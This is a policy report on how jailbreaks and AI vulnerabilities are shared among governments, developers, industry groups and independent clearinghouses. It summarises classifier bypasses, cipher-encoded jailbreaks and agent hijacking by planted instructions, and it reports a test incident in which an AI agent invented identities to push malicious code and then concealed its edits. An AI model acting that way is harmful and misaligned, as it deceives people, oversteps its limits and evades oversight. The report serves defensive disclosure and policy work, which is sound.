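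IAPS published an earlier design in 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which borrows from how researchers report software flaws. Anyone who finds that a model can do something dangerous tells a central coordinator, which passes the important reports to "defenders" who can act on them. For instance, a university team might discover that a new model can break into the controllers of water pumps. The coordinator would tell the agency that protects water systems, ideally before criminals made the same discovery.

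That system would give the government, developers and others an overview of dangerous capabilities across the industry and more time to respond. But it covers what models can do and leaves out how people misuse them. If a developer learned only that rival models can now attack water pumps, it would know what to test for but wouldn't know which jailbreak to block.

### What the United States has built

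The federal government has tried several channels since January 2025. Most deal with the security of software or of the companies themselves, and few would carry a warning about a jailbreak.

CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended. Under the playbook, companies that make or use AI systems can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA, which analyses the reports and can share warnings with its partners. The playbook deals with the cybersecurity of AI systems, so it could plausibly cover a jailbreak that lets an attacker take over a company's AI agent. It would be a poor fit for reporting a romance scammer who uses a model to write love letters.

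In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised that the Department of Homeland Security would set up an AI-ISAC with help from CAISI and the national cyber director's office. It also called on federal agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with the private sector, "as appropriate", through existing cyber channels. This is one of the plan's most useful promises, because "AI vulnerabilities" could easily include jailbreaks. The AI-ISAC, however, was mainly meant to pass threat information among critical infrastructure operators, such as power companies and hospitals, with developers as members or sources more than the main audience. When Hersman surveyed the existing channels in July 2026, she named CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum and ISACs in general, but no AI-ISAC, which suggests that it was not yet a working channel.

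President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created two further routes in June 2026. One is a clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle. The other is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

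An assessment of this kind could have given Anthropic and the administration a firmer basis for their argument in June, but it would not have told Anthropic how people were getting past the safeguards. The order also doesn't give developers any right to see the results. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

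Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced American AI. The threats include "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint attempts to break models' defences, help vetting staff, and better security for data centres. The memorandum does not require officials to share intelligence through them.

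The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, but it allows exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. This matters after the events of June, because the government could keep some of these exchanges going even if it fell out with a developer. The memorandum also tells officials to start work on a reserve of outside AI experts, much like the one IAPS proposed.

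On 8 December 2026, two months after the deadline, the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It did not say what it tells the labs, and any classified bulletins would be hard for outsiders to see. Developers do get some public warnings about threats to their own business. In a September advisory, the US had already accused Chinese AI companies of malicious distillation.

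By then another White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, was also at work. The task force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which labs give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders telling AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". The leaders have not announced a matching duty for the government to notify the companies.

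| Measure | What flows to developers | Jailbreaks or software flaws? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook, January 2025 | Warnings based on companies' voluntary reports | Attacks on AI systems, perhaps including some jailbreaks | Published, but CISA has since lost staff and partnerships |
| AI-ISAC, promised July 2025 | Threat information, mainly for critical infrastructure | AI security threats in general | Apparently not operating |
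| Federal sharing of known AI vulnerabilities, promised July 2025 | Flaws that agencies know about, at their discretion | Broad enough for both | No dedicated channel apparent |
| Model assessments under Executive Order 14409 | Classified findings on a model's hacking ability, at officials' discretion | Neither directly | Voluntary testing programme exists; extent of sharing unclear |
| Gold Eagle | Checked reports of software flaws, and news of patches | Software flaws | Launched July 2026 |
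| NSPM-11 partnerships | Possibly threat intelligence, joint testing and security help | Mainly theft and distillation; joint testing could find jailbreaks | Deadline passed on 3 October; NSA says it is working with labs |
| Super Intelligence Force reporting system | Nothing announced; labs warn the government | Jailbreaks, hacks and breaches | Planned |

So the one new system that explicitly covers jailbreaks sends information from companies to government. Officials could also send it the other way without a new law, since nothing in Executive Order 14409 or NSPM-11 stops the NSA from telling OpenAI about a jailbreak of Claude. They might prefer to keep the arrangement informal. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, who holds that post, wanted to work more closely with AI companies and warned against overregulating them. An informal arrangement suits a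 company on good terms with the White House better than one that can't count on officials to contact it.

### The argument over Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the most developed of these channels, and running it could teach officials a lot about running one for jailbreaks. The administration launched it on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the order's deadline. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA.

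AI models now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If researchers at four companies use their models to check the same open-source library, its one volunteer maintainer may get four reports of the same flaw, plus ten about flaws that don't exist. Gold Eagle's software is supposed to spot the duplicates, check which flaws are real and put the worst first. The reports go through the VINCE platform to Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which can arrange for the software's maker to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Gold Eagle should also get checked findings more quickly to software vendors, federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure.

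An AI developer can benefit from this as a software company. It might learn of a vulnerability in the code that serves its model, or avoid sending a maintainer a duplicate report. The order's wording covers only software vulnerabilities, and a jailbreak usually has no faulty line of code to patch. But the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon could probably handle jailbreaks too, since in April 2025 it published a notice about two that worked on several companies' models.

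In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, asked security specialists what they thought of Gold Eagle after its first month. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security firm, saw "no need for the government to step in here" because private companies were doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard had each started their own project. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at Homeland Security, asked why the government had not put more money into the existing system instead.

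Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's paper in June, said the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts for a programme of Gold Eagle's size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She added that coordinating who scans what "only works on the people inside the tent", and that most researchers will keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, said getting companies to contribute could be one of the biggest difficulties.

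Several specialists objected to the Treasury's role. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the choice. But Moussouris said researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA, and had no such relationship with the Treasury. Stamos wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which Congress had given the job of warning people about vulnerabilities. A single database of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for hackers.

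CISA published a fact sheet on 14 August stating that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, and that Gold Eagle would reduce risk to essential software and strengthen critical infrastructure. A spokesman for the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE said the institute would use automation and AI to sort the reports before they reached the analysts. This partly addresses the staffing problem, because software can remove duplicates, but somebody still has to persuade a reluctant vendor to fix a flaw. The fact sheet also reassures people who feared that CISA had no part in the clearinghouse. The critics have had no convincing reply to their concerns about the Treasury's leadership, the money and the security of the database. They also had reason to worry about CISA's standing, because the agency had no visible role in the Super Intelligence Force when Trump announced it in October, according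 to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

Some of the critics work for companies with competing products, including Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard. But Lorenc supported part of the plan, saying the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Cybersecurity Dive's experts liked this function best. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are trying to enter, so it can tell a water company which of two hundred patches to install first. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse that checked findings and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value" if the government ran it well.

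The doubts would apply to a channel for jailbreaks to different degrees. Volume would be a smaller problem, because only a few dozen companies train advanced models, whereas software flaws affect millions of programs. A central store would be at least as dangerous, because a thief could use a working jailbreak the same day. Trust would matter more, because the Treasury Secretary was among the officials who confronted Anthropic in June, and a developer might well hesitate to send its next jailbreak to a clearinghouse in his department.

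### Plans in Britain, the EU and China

Britain comes closest to regularly sending information back to developers, though mostly to one company at a time. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation, as it did with Fable, and tells them about the weaknesses it finds. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's main cyber defence body. Their joint 2025 post, *From bugs to bypasses*, discusses how developers could adapt the methods of software vulnerability disclosure to jailbreaks, and mainly covers how outside researchers can report bypasses to developers. A weakness found in one company's model may well affect another's, but no British law requires the institute to warn the second company.

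The EU's AI Act provides for warnings about dangerous models, but they go to the regulator. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give reasons and name a contact at the company. The AI Office can then demand information or investigate. The company may therefore learn of the danger from a request for documents, and other developers have no right to hear about it. The AI Office could turn a good alert into a bulletin with little extra work, since the scientists would already have described the facts.

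A national standards committee on cybersecurity published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The 2024 version calls for tracking vulnerabilities, threats and safety incidents in AI products, and for a mechanism through which developers and service providers report and share information about them. On paper this is broader than Gold Eagle, because it extends beyond software flaws. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and it doesn't specify who must send what to whom, or how quickly. Still, Chinese officials already have a list of companies to warn, because many public chatbots must register with the state before they launch.

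## The case for channels run by companies or independent bodies

The federal reporting system for jailbreaks is only planned, but six American developers already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's director wants policymakers to strengthen existing channels before they create new ones. IT-ISAC, an established cybersecurity group, thinks existing ISACs can carry warnings about AI. Some safety researchers want an independent body that would take reports from anyone and pass them to every company affected.

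### How the Forum's agreement works

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks from their most advanced models. The Forum had already tried this with work that members had published, including OpenAI's reports on misuse and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

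The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, or training data that an attacker has poisoned;
- threats from people trying to break into models or tamper with them, including who they are and which indicators give them away;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a new ability to help with biological weapons, attack computer networks or act autonomously.

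This suits jailbreaks better than everyday misuse such as romance scams, since the agreement is meant for risks to national security and public safety.

A company that receives information may use it for only nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum lists in its May 2026 brief. It may improve its threat detection, its safeguards, its monitoring for misuse and its plans for responding to incidents. It may test its models, look for similar vulnerabilities in its own systems, do safety research and write internal safety rules. It may also train its models, but only to make them safer. For example, if one member warns that its new model can suggest better ways to make a toxin, a rival can check its own model for the same ability, but it can't use the warning to build a better chemistry assistant.

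Without such limits, a company would be giving its competitors free research. The Forum says it has also built a legal and technical system that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, though it hasn't explained publicly how the system works. The Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that the people who receive the information are also building the defences, and would soon stop reading if most of it were irrelevant.

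Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that people who already trust each other can get results sooner than a new institution could (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He had in mind the Forum's agreement and the voluntary arrangements that many developers already have with CAISI. He also asked for guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to tell each other, and on when the government might have to publish what companies tell it.

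Hersman wants an official body to solve the same legal problem. Guidance may not be enough for jailbreaks that involve chemical weapons, but for most other jailbreaks a clear letter from the Justice Department could help a lot and would cost almost nothing.

### What the Forum has achieved

In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum says that its members have shared the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. These collections are practical because an engineer can run a whole set against a model overnight and see which jailbreaks work.

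Members have also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts. These are questions that either a medical student or a terrorist might ask, such as how a virus spreads between cells.

The progress report does not say how many exchanges there have been, how many members contributed, how long warnings took to arrive or which safeguards changed. It is therefore unclear whether all six companies swap jailbreaks every week or two of them have done so twice. The Forum could publish a yearly count without revealing any prompts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, who finds jailbreaks in advanced models, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, ask for figures on how much members use the channel.

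The best outside evidence that companies use the channel is Bloomberg's April 2026 story *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect rivals copying their models through distillation. The story relied on people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

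Distillation is a good candidate for information sharing because the culprits try to keep any one company from noticing it. The joint advisory on distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026 describes Chinese companies splitting their traffic among several providers and resellers for this purpose. One developer might see a few new accounts that use their full allowance from the first hour, which proves little. If a second developer sees accounts behaving the same way on the same day, both have a reason to investigate. The advisory itself recommends that developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see.

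The companies have a safety reason to do this as well as a commercial one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that a distilled copy can pick up a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Distillation also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to US officials' estimates described by one of Bloomberg's sources. That loss gives all three companies a strong motive to cooperate, and none of them is embarrassed by having been copied. A company that discovers a serious jailbreak in its own new model has much less reason to tell its rivals.

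### Can members rely on each other's candour?

The Fable dispute was a chance to use the agreement. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI are all members, and Amazon's finding was a jailbreak, which the agreement covers. No published account describes Amazon or Anthropic using the Forum to warn OpenAI, whose model, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws. They may have done so privately, but the agreement is voluntary, so they didn't have to.

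The Frontier Model Forum would answer that companies share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. That's a good argument against attaching penalties to the channel, but it doesn't justify withholding basic figures on the channel's use from the public. The Forum has promised more updates on what it has learned.

It has also started work on a problem that made the June dispute worse, the lack of agreement on how serious the jailbreak was. In November 2026 it proposed a common rating system, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks on how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. These criteria are close to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft scale. A shared scale would help members decide which findings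 to call the others about that night and which can wait for the next meeting.

### Developers outside the Forum

The agreement leaves out xAI, most deployers, and every developer based abroad, including Mistral in France and all the Chinese companies. The same jailbreak can affect companies inside and outside the agreement, because a prompt that works on one model often works on others.

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok's developer, xAI, is outside the Forum, so the result at first seems a good argument for admitting it.

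But Google, which makes Gemini, is a founding member and had been in the agreement for sixteen months. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. So Google probably could have learned about better defences from its fellow members. It may have had other reasons for not adopting them, such as the cost or the number of innocent questions they would block. Either way, Forum membership did not give Gemini strong safeguards, and xAI might not have done much better if it had been invited.

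The Forum plans to admit other leading developers to the agreement, starting with a voluntary trial, and to build channels to governments where needed. Starting small makes sense, since six companies can learn to trust each other more easily than sixty. Chinese developers will be harder to include. The agencies accuse Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of large-scale distillation, and members use the channel to catch companies that do this, so members are unlikely to invite either company. If a jailbreak of Claude also works on Moonshot's Kimi, Moonshot will have to learn about it another way.

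The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of the Forum's members also want to launch a separate safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest. A standards body could require its members to share jailbreaks, which the Forum's agreement does not do. It would also give the same few companies even more control over the system.

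### IT-ISAC and the groups that already exist

When the Trump administration promised an AI-ISAC in July 2025, the ISAC for information technology companies (IT-ISAC) replied that it was unnecessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, like phishing emails and custom malware, none of which has its own ISAC. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most, and splitting off AI would make that harder.

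IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and in dedicated groups, and it exchanges intelligence with the ISACs of other industries. Those ISACs know their own members, so the hospital ISAC, for example, can explain what a threat means for hospitals. IT-ISAC adds that if the government has intelligence about AI threats, there is "nothing that prevents them from sharing this today".

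IT-ISAC has an interest in this argument, because a new AI-ISAC might compete with it for members and for officials' attention. The argument is still right in many cases. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write flawless phishing emails to hospitals in Hungary. The hospitals need to know the sender's domain and what the emails look like. Whether a person or a model wrote the text makes little difference to them, and an ISAC can warn them in the usual way.

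A warning about a jailbreak is useful mainly to the developers whose models it affects. Suppose a student finds a prompt that makes four companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. Those four developers can test the prompt and change their safeguards, but a hospital has no address to block and no update to install. Somebody also has to judge whether the answers would really help an attacker, which takes a microbiologist more than a network analyst. Sending the warning to hundreds of companies that can't use it would also increase the risk that the prompt leaks.

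IT-ISAC writes about companies that attackers might target with AI, but a jailbreak warning has to reach the companies whose models the attackers are using. IT-ISAC could set up a small group for model developers, with its own biologists and stricter confidentiality rules. That might be quicker than founding an organisation, but the group would be much like the Frontier Model Forum.

The ISACs are better suited to the cases in between. An insurance company, for example, might use an AI agent built on another company's model to answer customers' emails. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent send back other customers' records. The insurer's competitors may well use similar agents, and an insurance industry group could warn them. The Forum's agreement doesn't cover them. Meserole says the Forum's channel complements the work of the ISACs, which seems a sensible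 division of labour.

### Opening the channel to outside researchers

Outside researchers find many jailbreaks but often struggle to get anyone to respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak of its model. He included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Both pay rewards for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The company also grades each finding by its own private criteria,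 and it has an obvious incentive to call a serious one minor.

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) can stop a warning from spreading. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI under an NDA, and then discovers it also works on Gemini, may not be allowed to tell Google. The alternative is to post it on social media, where Google's staff will see it at the same time as everyone else.

Anthropic set up a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks after the Fable affair. Anyone can use it without signing an NDA, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. It doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because the government had pressured the company, and they want every developer to do the same for other dangers. They also want NDAs that keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers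 tell governments and other affected developers about jailbreaks.

Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. A researcher would prove their identity and submit a finding once. Specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous and grade the jailbreak on a standard scale. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and everyone would keep the details secret for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix. Afterwards the researcher could publish a general account and collect a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish figures on how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

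Under this plan the government would be one recipient among several, so a developer would not have to depend on officials to pass the warning on. Companies' candour would also matter less, because a developer could not hide a jailbreak that an outsider had already reported. But if criminals are using a jailbreak that no researcher has found, the evidence is in a developer's logs, and the clearinghouse would learn of it only if the developer chose to report it. The clearinghouse would also have no secret intelligence to share.

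Google has objected to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that jailbreaks take long-term work by people from several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if Google is right about the hardest ones, not hearing about them seems unlikely to speed up the work.

### FLARE-AI

Part of this clearinghouse already exists as a demonstration. FLARE-AI, an open-source website launched in July 2026, lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and prepare one report for many recipients. It grew out of about two years' work on what its creators call coordinated flaw disclosure. In software security, coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw privately and agreeing when to go public. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So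 We Built One* that they had earlier argued for extending this to safety problems and for legally protecting researchers who act in good faith.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CISA and the CERT Coordination Center, and found that only three let people report anonymously. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not normally pass reports on, so the person who found a flaw had to contact each affected company separately. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and a careful researcher who wanted to warn a dozen companies could spend a day or more filling them in.

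A researcher who reports a flaw through the FLARE-AI website must answer six questions, and further questions appear only if relevant. The site then suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. The researcher chooses among them, and the site produces a file that the recipients' computers can read. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the site does not accept the material and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, since possessing it can be a crime.

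At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. One route sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon through VINCE, the platform that Gold Eagle also uses. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that analysts there can check whether other companies' products have the same weakness and arrange for everyone to hear about it. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard label security teams use to track a vulnerability.

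Unlike the Forum's agreement, this would let smaller developers and deployers hear about a flaw without being members. But Moussouris worries that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for Gold Eagle. FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, so it could well lengthen the analysts' backlog unless somebody pays for more staff.

### MITRE's incident-sharing scheme

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has run a channel for AI incidents since October 2024. It also manages the CVE list and a database through which airlines and others share safety data, so it has long experience handling information that companies would rather keep private.

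Anyone can submit an incident to the scheme, whether it was an attack or an accident. MITRE removes identifying details and passes the result to a group of trusted organisations. MITRE (2024) says that an organisation that submits an incident is considered for membership of that group. This gives companies a reason to contribute even if nobody requires them to. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE body behind the scheme, says that incidents are recorded in a version of STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats. Security teams can therefore load them into tools they already have.

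To encourage candour, MITRE offers companies anonymity and has tried to keep its reporting form short. Its representative told IT Brew (2024) that companies could share incidents without worrying about their reputations, and that MITRE had deliberately limited the number of required questions. However, Longpre and colleagues later counted 15 required questions and 53 in all, which made the form the longest in their survey.

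The organizations that helped MITRE build the scheme included Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Verizon and the financial industry's ISAC, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The scheme was designed largely by companies that use AI and companies that protect them, so it's a natural place for a bank to learn how someone tricked another bank's chatbot. Anthropic is less likely to first hear about a jailbreak of Claude there.

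MITRE also uses what it learns to update ATLAS, its public catalogue of methods people use to attack AI systems. In May 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) said it had moved ATLAS to monthly updates, added more than 45 techniques and helped produce a first "Rapid Response Report" on an emerging incident. Such a report is close to a threat bulletin from an independent body, and any company can benefit from the public catalogue. Monthly updates are still slow for a jailbreak that people are already sharing online.

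### Could wider disclosure help attackers?

All these schemes would give more people access to working jailbreaks, and one dishonest or careless recipient could undo the benefit. The Forum limits this risk by keeping the group small, and MITRE vets the organisations that receive its data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely on identity checks and a period of secrecy. After that period, researchers could describe their work but not publish the full prompts.

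They also point out that keeping jailbreaks secret is already failing. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members to jailbreak models, and Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. Researchers who can't find a responsible way to report a jailbreak sometimes publish it, and less scrupulous ones could sell it. The risk of a leak from a clearinghouse should therefore be weighed against the leaks that happen without one. A clearinghouse looks clearly better for ordinary jailbreaks, which combine tricks that are already public. If a rare jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon, it would be wise to send the full prompt only to developers who can show that their models are vulnerable.

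The period of secrecy should work well for models that run on a developer's own computers, because the developer can change a safeguard once and protect every user, without waiting for millions of people to install an update. Secrecy works badly for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't change the copies that people already have. In that case the secrecy might have to last as long as people keep using the model.

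## What governments know that developers do not

Hersman's argument for a government channel depends on officials knowing useful things that developers do not. That knowledge could come from the government's own tests of models, intelligence on hostile groups, reports from several companies that make sense only when combined, and secret research on weapons. Public evidence is plentiful for the tests but patchy for the other three sources.

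### What government testers found in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI tried to break into ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities the testers found. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

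CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. Its staff then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took longer. From May 2025 its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and wrote more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described ways to get dangerous material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI fixed these by changing the product's configuration. Others led it to retrain classifiers or enforce its rules differently. OpenAI doesn't say how long the repairs took. The two teams met about once a week,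 and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after each round of repairs. By the end, UK AISI thought that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would be flagged so often that OpenAI would probably ban them before they finished.

Both bodies also tested the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that an early classifier could miss the danger entirely if a prompt falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed the exchange, a flaw Anthropic then patched. A more sophisticated universal jailbreak encoded the harmful conversation so that the usual detection methods failed, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal. Anthropic doesn't say how long any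 of the repairs took.

The testers had help that a criminal would not get. OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic showed testers the classifiers' scores, which let them tell after each attempt whether they were getting closer.

Officials therefore had the skill to find these flaws, but they depended on the companies for access. In September 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Later that month, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from it. The institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so OpenAI had not cut it off completely.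 But if a developer withholds a model, the institute will have much less to tell that developer, or anyone else, about the model's weaknesses.

### Did anyone tell the other developers?

Neither company's account mentions CAISI or UK AISI warning a second developer. Other developers could learn something from the accounts, which both companies published on 12 September 2025. An engineer at Google could have read Anthropic's and checked whether a false claim of human review also got past Google's classifiers. But the engineer would not have seen the prompts, and some of the attacks were months old by then.

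The two government bodies, CAISI and AISI, seem to have viewed their wider role as giving general advice. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the two were working towards best practices, and AISI welcomed the companies' accounts as a way to share broader lessons. Such advice helps a company design its next safeguards but does little for one whose current product has the same vulnerability.

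Some of the findings would not have applied to other companies' systems. Anthropic says certain jailbreaks were built around its specific defences, and the two ChatGPT Agent flaws were in OpenAI's own software. But ciphers and hijacked agents are much more general problems. UK AISI was testing both companies' safeguards in the same year, so its staff may have been the only people able to check whether a trick that beat one company's classifiers also beat the other's. A warning based on that comparison would have been hard for either company to produce alone.

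### UK AISI's cyber test of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more alarming discovery, which came by accident from a test of seven models on two simulated computer networks, with 122 runs in all. To see what the models could do at their best, the institute gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving one of the machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

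In ten of the runs, AI agents had acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human reviewer refused the change. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

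UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected, but its report gives no date for telling Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute published the report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. 吕 (2026) reports the companies' replies in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, a story for the Chinese news site Yicai. Anthropic said it was gathering details from the institute and studying records of Claude's reasoning to find out what the model had understood about its situation. OpenAI said that the safeguards around test environments had to improve along with the models.

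This time every developer could read about the problem and get practical advice within days. UK AISI recommended justifying internet access for each test, watching agents live, and checking that the task can be solved as intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. A developer could make those changes the same week, so the report is about as close to a threat bulletin as anything the institute has published.

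It helped that the mistake was partly the institute's own, so it had no company's secret to protect. Developers were also making similar discoveries independently. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

The institute could still offer a second opinion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they were better at recognising a test. If the second explanation is right, the good results are weak evidence of how the models will behave in real use. A company that has just released one of those models shouldn't be the only one judging which explanation is right.

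### The September 2026 distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory is the clearest public example of a federal threat bulletin for AI developers, because it describes a threat to them and recommends responses. Anyone may share it, and two days later WaterISAC sent it to water companies, few of which have an advanced model to protect (*Joint Advisory*, 2026).

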